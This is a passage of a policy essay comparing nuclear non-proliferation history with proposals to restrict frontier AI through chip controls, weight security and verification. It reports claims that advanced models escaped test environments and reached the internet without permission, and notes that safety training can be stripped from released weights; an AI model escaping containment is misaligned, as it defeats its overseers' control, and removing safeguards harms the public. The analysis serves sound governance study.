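The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who has spent decades among American weapons scientists, argued in a 1999 article that Western experts take for granted a division between countries that can be trusted with the bomb and countries that cannot, and rarely test it against the record. *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (Gusterson, 2006) gives a shorter version of the argument and considers four common reasons for keeping the bomb from poor countries: that they cannot afford it, that deterrence would be unstable there, that their engineers are careless and that their governments are immature. Gusterson borrows Edward Said's term "orientalism" for the Western habit of imagining the East as its own irrational opposite.

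Gusterson then applies each reason to the West. When commentators told India in 1998 to spend its money on schools and hospitals, the United States was spending 4 percent of its national product on the military and India 2.8 percent. Advocates for homeless Americans estimated that there were two million of them. Commentators also worried about short missile flights between India and Pakistan, but the superpowers had long faced possible submarine attacks with very little warning. In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he added that Britain, France and the United States all decided to build the bomb without any public debate, although experts often describe public opinion as a restraint that democracies have and developing countries lack.

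Gusterson's examples make it hard to justify exempting the old nuclear powers from scrutiny, but they do not show that new ones are safe. Sagan worries about newcomers largely because of the American record, which he thinks was alarming, so Gusterson's evidence if anything strengthens his case. It does undermine the argument of the physicist Hans Bethe, whom Gusterson quotes as saying that "more responsible countries" need nuclear weapons to deter Third World countries from using theirs. Anyone who argues this has to show that those countries are more responsible, and being rich or having had the weapon for longer does not prove it.

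### What the nuclear powers wanted

Some of the best evidence on motive comes from asking who loses when another country gets the bomb. Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, divides countries into those that could invade the new nuclear state and those that could not. A country that could invade loses in five ways:

- It may no longer dare to intervene there.
- Its threats to do so become less credible.
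- A regional nuclear crisis may draw in its forces.
- It has to spend money and attention on the problem.
- Allies that get their own bomb need its protection less.

Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, criticizes both sides of the proliferation debate for considering only its total effect and ignoring who bears it. He argues that the United States has the most to lose when another country gets the bomb because it can send troops almost anywhere. A country too weak to invade the new nuclear state does not face these losses, and may benefit if the bomb restrains a stronger rival. Kroenig uses this difference to explain why France gave Israel sensitive nuclear help between 1959 and 1965, and why Russia and China worried less than the United States about a nuclear-armed Iran.

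American officials sometimes said much the same. A 1992 planning document quoted in American Affairs warned that unchecked proliferation could tempt Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons and lead them towards global competition. The historian Francis Gavin believes that preventing the spread of the bomb has been a central aim of American strategy since 1945, pursued out of national interest. He calls the benefits to global security "welcome by-products" (quoted in Maddux and Macdonald, 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*).

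In 2015 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as superpower collusion. Their game-theoretic model combines two older accounts of the treaty, one as a grand bargain that most states join because they prefer it to a world full of nuclear arsenals, and the other as a cartel that the superpowers impose. Coe and Vaynman think the treaty depends on both consent and coercion. A few governments want the bomb whatever the rest do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but they can manage this only if most states comply willingly. The superpowers also have to act together, because otherwise one could let its allies arm while the other held its own back. Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that each superpower had with a newly nuclear ally, the United States with France and the Soviet Union with China.

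Leopoldo Nuti, one of the historians in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubts that last step. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. This would make fear of nuclear war a bigger part of the motive. That fear is hard to separate from the wish to keep an advantage, because one of the five disadvantages Kroenig lists, being drawn into a regional nuclear crisis, is a danger to the whole world as well as to American power. The documents show that the powers valued their advantage, but not that it was their only motive.

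The claim that non-proliferation has the effect of protecting the existing nuclear powers is easier to support. A government without a bomb must take the threat of invasion more seriously. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Nobody has invaded North Korea since it first tested a bomb in 2006. Neither case is decisive. Nobody had invaded North Korea in the previous fifty years either, when it relied on artillery near Seoul and an alliance with China. But nuclear weapons deter attack, so limiting who has them probably affects which countries can attack others.

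### The promise to disarm

In return, the five nuclear-weapon states promised in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. They have tended to read this as a duty to make an honest effort when conditions allow, while many other states read it as a duty to achieve disarmament.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice sided largely with the second group. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be legal. The judges split evenly on the hardest part of that question, and the president's casting vote left open whether it could be legal in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them "to a conclusion". The ruling was advisory and bound nobody, and Singh noted that the established nuclear powers all decried it.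 At the treaty's review conference in 2000, the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, again without a date.

When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, according to Asterisk. The United States and Russia now have roughly 10,500, a cut of more than four-fifths. The nuclear powers can fairly call that disarmament, but critics answer that the superpowers were removing a vast surplus, that what remains could still destroy any country, and that the reductions have largely stopped.

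New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that those arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions. He leads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, and concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that China's build-up is accelerating and that France has announced an expansion of its programme.

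Many states without nuclear weapons had already lost patience. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, which forbids its parties to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the allies under American protection, so it has not removed any warheads. Nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the ban treaty added a rule that applies equally to all its parties, like the existing rules on chemical and biological weapons.

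### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document. They failed to agree in 2015, when the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022, when Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. In May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row.

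The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected this and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and did not put the document to a decision.

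The five powers' changes to the rest of the text are better evidence for the critics. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals, even though they disagreed bitterly about one another's. According to the United Nations record, delegates removed or weakened several passages, including references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. Singh had warned in 1998 that the extension would create that entitlement. The final draft asked the five only for "constructive dialogue", which might help future arms control.

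Elbahtimy, who watched the last day, reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether this diluted text passed. He thinks the treaty's strength depends on governments continuing to accept it, so he rejects the view that it can work just as well without such agreements. The legal obligations remain in force, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the treaty's five nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs. Chatham House recalls that in 1985, when the world was much more heavily armed, Washington and Moscow put their quarrels aside and helped the conference reach agreement.

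### India, Israel and Iran

Critics also say that governments apply the rules more leniently to their friends. After India's test in 1974, countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control the trade. Its guidelines later barred sales to any state, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In September 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India. In return, India promised to separate its military plants from its civilian ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. India could now keep its bombs and still buy the reactors and fuel that the treaty offers to states that give up the bomb. Pakistan got no such exemption. Supporters of the deal said that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology, and that inspecting some of its reactors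 was better than inspecting almost none. They also wanted India as a partner against China. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises research which found that Washington portrayed India both as a responsible partner and as a potentially irresponsible non-Western state.

Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its arsenal does not violate it. American governments first tried to prevent the Israeli bomb, then settled for persuading Israel not to test or announce it. They took a similar approach to Pakistan and South Africa. In the forum edited by Maddux and Macdonald, Julia Macdonald accepts that Washington pressed these countries harder than people often assume, but suspects it would have gone further if they had been less useful. It could, for example, have required Israel to join the treaty before selling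 it F-4 fighters. The United States needed Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

Iran did join the treaty, and in June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. By then it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above what power stations need and close to weapon grade. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the board's finding, and the United States joined in later that month. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The attacks can be seen as enforcement against a government that had promised not to build a bomb and seemed to be nearing one. But neither attacker was acting for the IAEA or the Security Council, and Israel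 had built its own arsenal outside the treaty.

Defenders of the system can say that India and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Iran did and is bound by it. That legal distinction is fair, but it creates a bad incentive. India stayed out, built the bomb and got a trade deal. North Korea left and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in and was. A government worried about its security might conclude that Iran's mistake was to join, or to stop short of building a weapon. But uneven enforcement is a reason to apply a rule evenly, not necessarily to abandon it, just as a speed limit may still be right even if the police stop only poor drivers.

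### What the states without the bomb gain

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had run American non-proliferation policy under Carter, gave the fullest reply to the critics. In his 1985 article *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*, he argued that most states accept an unequal treaty because the equal alternative, a bomb for every state that wants one, would leave them in more danger. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Nye (2022) again argued that all countries would benefit more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation system than from arsenals of their own. But in his 1986 book *Nuclear Ethics*, he held that the nuclear powers may keep their weapons only for limited self-defence, and that they must reduce the risk of war and, over time, their reliance on the bomb.

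The main benefit Nye has in mind comes from the neighbours. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build the bomb, and each outcome is worth some number of points to each of them. The points are invented, and A's score is listed first.

| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to build the bomb. Each scores one point more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If outsiders penalize anyone who builds by two points, holding back becomes the better choice for both, and each gets 3. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models the spread of the bomb as a large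 number of such local dilemmas, which the superpowers can resolve with a suitable mix of threats and bribes. Countries like Argentina and Brazil gain from this even if the superpowers act for selfish reasons.

The same table shows why India refused. China, one of its two main rivals, had already built the bomb, and the treaty allowed China to keep it. India's choice was between a 1 without the bomb and a 2 with it, and a two-point penalty would have deterred it only by making the bomb worse than going without it. Japan also faced a nuclear-armed China, but an American guarantee made its position much better than a 1. So the treaty suits countries whose rivals are also bound by it or whose allies are nuclear powers. Most countries fit one of these descriptions, which helps explain why so many governments signed, but a few are left with a real grievance.

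Non-nuclear states can benefit from non-proliferation and still resent it. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that much of the developing world sees the system's problems as overwhelmingly about fairness. Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* notes that people have seldom argued about access to other technologies in such moral terms. One reason may be that countries that were late to adopt gunpowder or steam power did not have to promise to forgo them. Non-nuclear states can more easily accept an inequality if it is temporary, if it makes them safer too, and if those who benefit accept duties in return. They have less reason to accept one that looks permanent, or further restrictions that apply only to them, such as limits on enriching uranium for power stations.

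Harald Müller argues in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that it is dangerous for governments to ignore these feelings. He cites research in fields from brain science to experimental economics showing that people care about justice as well as gain. In a well-known experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Many people reject very unequal offers, even though any share would make them richer. If governments behave at all like this, the nuclear powers cannot keep the treaty going just by pointing out that everyone is safer with it.

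### Whether the treaty restrains its members

These replies hold only if the treaty keeps states from building the bomb. This is hard to tell because states with no interest in the bomb lose nothing by signing, so members would pursue it less often than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. In a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how willing governments were to make treaty commitments and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

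The result makes it harder to dismiss the treaty as a list of states that never wanted the bomb. But some of the difference may still come from intentions that nobody could measure, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes while they were members. Other researchers credit the measures that back up the treaty. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers form a cartel, and predicts that such cartels will weaken as great powers compete. Bell and Anderson (2023) believe that American policy has helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons but is becoming less effective, partly because the United States has lost legitimacy. If they are right, a reputation for unfairness is a practical problem for the policy as well as a moral one.

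South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white minority government decided to disarm in 1989, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that the bombs had existed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and President de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Many people also suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. The treaty did not cause the decision, but it gave South Africa a recognised way to prove to inspectors that the bombs were gone. South Africa disarmed without waiting for the five recognised nuclear powers, which shows that a country can benefit from giving up the bomb while others keep it. Its later governments helped to negotiate the treaty's extension in 1995, but they have not accepted this inequality as permanent,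 and have pressed the five to disarm and joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### More holders or fewer weapons

Nuclear possession would be equal if every state had the weapons or if none did. The complaint about unfairness is not a reason to prefer either outcome. Someone who agrees with Waltz that the bomb makes states cautious could choose to let more states have it. Someone who accepts the premises about accidents, rash decisions and weak checks has to choose fewer weapons, because on those premises spreading them to more states would increase the danger.

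Most of the critics favor fewer weapons. Gusterson said in 2017 that any country can end up with an irrational leader, so the world will be safe only if it abolishes the bomb. Himal Southasian opposed India's tests for a similar reason, and mocked the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. Even Singh said he would prefer universal disarmament, and defended the Indian bomb as the option left when the other nuclear powers refused to disarm.

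The five could reply that any limit has to fall somewhere. If every additional holder increases the danger, it may be right to stop at five or nine even though the stopping point is an accident of history. This is a good argument against a tenth nuclear-armed state, but it gives the existing ones no reason to keep their weapons, let alone build more. How much reductions by the existing powers would help depends on where the danger comes from. A newcomer with fifty warheads would add about 0.4 percent to the world's total. If the risk of an accident were proportional to the number of warheads, the United States and Russia could more than offset the newcomer by scrapping one percent of theirs. That cut would achieve nothing if the risk depended only on the number of governments with the bomb. The risk probably depends on both numbers, so cutting existing arsenals and preventing new states from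 getting the bomb should both reduce the danger.

Total disarmament would be risky. A government that hid a few bombs in a disarmed world would have an enormous advantage, and countries that now rely on American nuclear protection might want their own arsenals if they lost it. These risks may excuse the five recognized nuclear powers for not having disarmed completely, but it is harder to see how they justify deleting a call for urgent negotiations.

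If the five recognised nuclear powers will not disarm, a country in India's position is still owed something, perhaps a security guarantee or limits on its rival's arsenal. Building its own bomb is the remedy that endangers other countries most. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998 to correct an inequality with China, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Bangladesh and Nepal, which had no bomb and no say in either decision, then had two openly nuclear-armed rivals in their region.

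## AI controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and whether access can be limited

The fourth premise is that governments can limit access without unacceptable drawbacks. They have managed this fairly well with nuclear weapons, largely because nobody can build one without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To do the same with frontier AI models, governments have to find something they can withhold that developers need just as much.

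### A plan for chips, weights and deployed models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers the fullest plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. They expect the United States and China to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to building an AI that would let one country dominate the other. They want governments to keep the technology from terrorist groups and "small pariah states", which they consider too unpredictable to deter in this way.

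This aim is narrower than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the treaty as a way to keep fissile material from terrorists, but its main articles restrict states, including rich and stable ones like Japan. They also cite a closer precedent, the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. They hope China will guard its AI chips for similar reasons, since neither China nor the United States gains if terrorists get them. However, in their example of smuggling, a company in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and sends them illegally to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small state.

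Under the plan, sellers of the best AI chips would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Buyers who diverted chips could face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases. Officials would also verify that old chips had been scrapped, so that nobody could report chips broken and then sell them.

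Some of the enforcement could be built into the chip's firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip could establish its rough position by exchanging signals with several landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so if a landmark gets a reply within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The firmware could disable a chip that left its approved country or whose owner failed to renew a cryptographic permit. It could also block connections to unapproved chips, making large clusters harder to assemble. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to provide perfect security.

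Their plan for protecting weights is meant to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign spies. They think keeping out a superpower would take years and drive away much of the foreign talent that American companies depend on. They want companies to restrict access to the weights and vet staff more closely, and governments to share intelligence about hackers. They consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival government, because nobody can recall weights that anyone could download, so they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match an expert virologist.

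A terrorist could still try to misuse a model as an ordinary customer. To prevent this, developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, scan both questions and answers, and check the identity of users who need sensitive help. A virologist could then get answers that an anonymous user could not. Government testers with access to classified knowledge about weapons would try to defeat these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing here, because the best safeguards change too quickly for an agency to prescribe them. All these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, because someone with a private copy can remove the safety training and use the model without an identity check.

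### Amodei's comparison with nuclear material

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed something like the American system for aircraft for now. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may one day, perhaps soon, look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need tougher rules. He warned against designing rules for dangers that had not yet emerged.

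A September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, omits Amodei's condition and reports him as describing today's strongest models as nuclear materials. Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, reports Amodei's sentence more accurately but uses it to argue for nuclear-style control now.

Amodei's June essay uses another nuclear comparison to justify a different policy. He writes that all future geopolitical strategy will have to take account of AI, as it does nuclear weapons but perhaps even more so, and that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He concludes that democracies should share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. His argument concerns advantage more than accidents or misuse, and it resembles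 Kroenig's explanation of why strong states oppose the spread of the bomb. Amodei would let other countries join the coalition if they met its standards, and he fears that autocracies could use AI to make repression permanent. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the whole comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input, though they accept that computing chips come closest. If they are right, the fourth premise fails for AI even if the other three are true.

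Weights are also easy to copy. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot detect the theft by measuring a shortage, as they can with plutonium. South Africa could show inspectors that it had dismantled its bombs, but a company that deleted its weights could not prove that no copy remained. Copying affects the third premise as well as the fourth, because one release can move a model from a company with safety staff to millions of people who have no colleague to stop them.

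A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how its enemies treat it. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like the combustion engine or the aircraft carrier, whose value depends on how well it performs. This complicates the first two premises, because a thousand new holders of a weak model may add less danger than one new holder of a strong model. It also makes a treaty harder to write. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could classify states by whether they had exploded a device before 1967, but governments have no agreed test of when an AI model becomes dangerous. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the question of whether rival powers could see each other cross such a threshold. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might give its first owner a sudden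 and lasting advantage. That would make AI more like the bomb, but they regard the idea as unproven.

Governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build most frontier models and sell access to them. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of these companies with an American president who can order a nuclear strike alone. One person can decide to release a model that others may use to harm many people. This supports the worry about weak checks in the third premise. But private ownership makes an external check possible. No higher authority can inspect the American arsenal or forbid its use, whereas a government can inspect the models of a company on its territory and forbid their use. For the fourth premise, this means limiting access may be easier within a country than between countries.

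Limiting access to a technology also does more harm when more people need it for ordinary purposes. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most people lose little from strict controls on uranium. AI has uses in nearly every industry, so people would lose far more from controls that kept it from ordinary businesses. Horowitz and Kahn add that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons, but nobody regulates physics doctorates as strictly as weapons. Röhrlich cautions against exaggerating the contrast between the two technologies. Governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work too, and most proliferation crises, including the one over Iran's enrichment, have been disputes about where that line lies.

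AI has also caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported in 2026 that advanced models had escaped their test environments and reached the internet without permission. This alarmed officials in Washington but caused no large-scale damage. There is therefore less evidence for the first two premises than in the nuclear case, and voters have less reason to accept burdensome controls. Still, Hiroshima did not lead quickly to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombing.

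The essay also argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. Even with an input that can be withheld, the system mostly stopped governments that others could persuade, pay or frighten. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes after intense American pressure, including threats to cut off military support. Sweden and Switzerland decided that the bomb cost too much. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were more determined and built it anyway.

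### Whether the comparison needs a close likeness

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ in many ways, but argues that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that do not require the technologies to be alike. The comparison gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals that might otherwise seem absurd.

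Studies of nuclear history and arms races offer lessons for AI that would be useful even if AI chips had nothing in common with uranium. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's secrecy. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before a breakthrough, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a technology race, which combines features of arms races and patent races, investment in safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that a country will not think a system fair if it locks in a rival's lead.

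This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon the comparison altogether, but it does little to support the fourth premise. If we learn from the Baruch Plan that a proposed control on AI would fail, the lesson is valuable, but the control would still fail. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so the review leaves out researchers who examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often the comparison misleads people.

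### Compute as a substitute for uranium

Several proposals would limit access to AI by withholding chips. The Foreign Affairs essay describes a plan by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with adequate regulation could have powerful chips. In Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the works Hatz reviews, member states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

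The supply of advanced chips is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design. Hendrycks and colleagues write that compute largely determines how capable a model is. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said that chips and the tools for making them were the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

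Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this concentration will last. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Export controls strengthen that incentive by making substitutes more valuable. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that know-how that is slightly behind the best is spreading quickly and is still highly effective.

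Smuggling does less damage to chip controls than it would to nuclear safeguards. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium could be enough for a bomb, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so someone who smuggled a hundred would be almost no closer to training one. A hundred chips would, however, be plenty to run a model whose weights were already public. Chip controls can therefore limit who makes frontier models even if a few chips are smuggled, but they do much less to limit who uses those models once the weights are released.

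Efficiency is a bigger problem. Physics sets a lower limit on the fissile material that a bomb needs. Better designs have only about halved the amount. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Suppose a restricted group can get only 1/k of the compute that a leading developer used, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of f every year. The group can match the developer's original model after

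T = log k / log f

years. If the group has one percent of the compute, so that k is 100, and the requirement falls threefold each year, it catches up after about 4.2 years. Restricting it to a tenth of a percent adds only another 2.1 years. If the group's own supply of compute also doubles every year, the original 4.2 years shrinks to about 2.6. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why tighter controls give diminishing returns. With uranium, f is close to 1, so log f is close to zero and the wait becomes extremely long.

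The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed rules for large developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Anthropic proposes replacing this threshold later with one based on what models can do, because it expects that the compute needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall.

### What inspectors could check

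An IAEA inspector can measure uranium and compare the result with the records. Inspectors could also count AI chips, but they would learn only who was able to train a powerful model. The same data centre might be training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and companies and governments would be reluctant to reveal that.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could read a facility's code and commands and report only whether it had kept to the rules, without revealing any secrets. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector, which might be as hard as trusting each other.

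*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes human evaluators instead. Each company would give an outside team the same kind of access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such a team. Evaluators inside a company can check whether it follows its own safety rules, but they learn nothing about undeclared facilities. Iraq exploited the same weakness in nuclear safeguards before 1991. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the enormous ones that train frontier models today, but if efficiency gains made it possible to train such models at smaller sites, those would be easier to hide.

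These problems will take time to solve. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to recommend that experts do the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models already give the public much of what chip controls and secure data centres are supposed to withhold. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects measurements of how far these models trail the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's latest figure for general capabilities, from May 2026, is an average gap of four months since January. It had estimated about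 three months in October 2025.

For example, Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The scores are rough estimates, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

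Other researchers found similar gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Companies may also have stronger closed models they have not released, in which case the gap between open models and the best closed ones is larger than any of these figures.

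A lag of this kind only delays access. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack. If the company protects the weights and its safeguards hold, only its staff and approved customers can use that ability. By July or August an open-weight model can do the same, and anyone can download it, strip out the safety training and keep a copy. No later inspection can undo the release. One AI developer can therefore do the expensive work for everyone else, whereas each new nuclear state has to make or obtain its own fissile material, however many others have already done so.

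Chip scarcity would still limit how many copies of a model a group could run at once. This matters for a large cyberattack, which may need many copies working together, but less for someone seeking advice on making a pathogen. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance the best models had reached a year or less earlier.

The length of the delay depends partly on a few companies' choices. If most of them stopped releasing weights but one continued, the public would still get that company's models. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and an American ban would achieve little while Chinese companies kept publishing. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, thanks partly to export controls, yet Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by only months. Nobody knows how small the gap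 would be without the controls.

### What the delay could be used for

Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time, and say that policymakers must then decide how to use it. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the strongest closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers had an open model capable of finding them. They would need to work quickly, since Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a quick repair protects only those who install it. If open models trail closed ones by six months and a hospital takes a year to update its software, attackers with an open model have six months to exploit the flaw.

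A delay may help less against biological attacks. Amodei notes that attackers may have a strong advantage there, and governments take longer to produce and distribute vaccines and protective equipment than a company takes to send out a software update. Anthropic's proposed rules include investment in protecting society from both kinds of attack.

Amodei also wants time for research on alignment, or making models reliably behave as their developers intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He believes today's models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other ways he would use the time, including more testing and better ways to understand what happens inside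 a model.

To get this time, the leading companies would have to slow down, which could shrink their lead. If they waited three months while open-weight developers continued at the same speed, a six-month lead would fall to three. This is one reason Amodei combines his call for a slower pace with restrictions on chips for China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model). He opposes a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

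Horowitz and Kahn mention that the companies and governments that are ahead could also use the time to extend their lead or win more of the market. If they did only that, hospitals and software users would be no better protected when the open models caught up.

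## Open or restricted AI models: accidents, misuse and concentration of power

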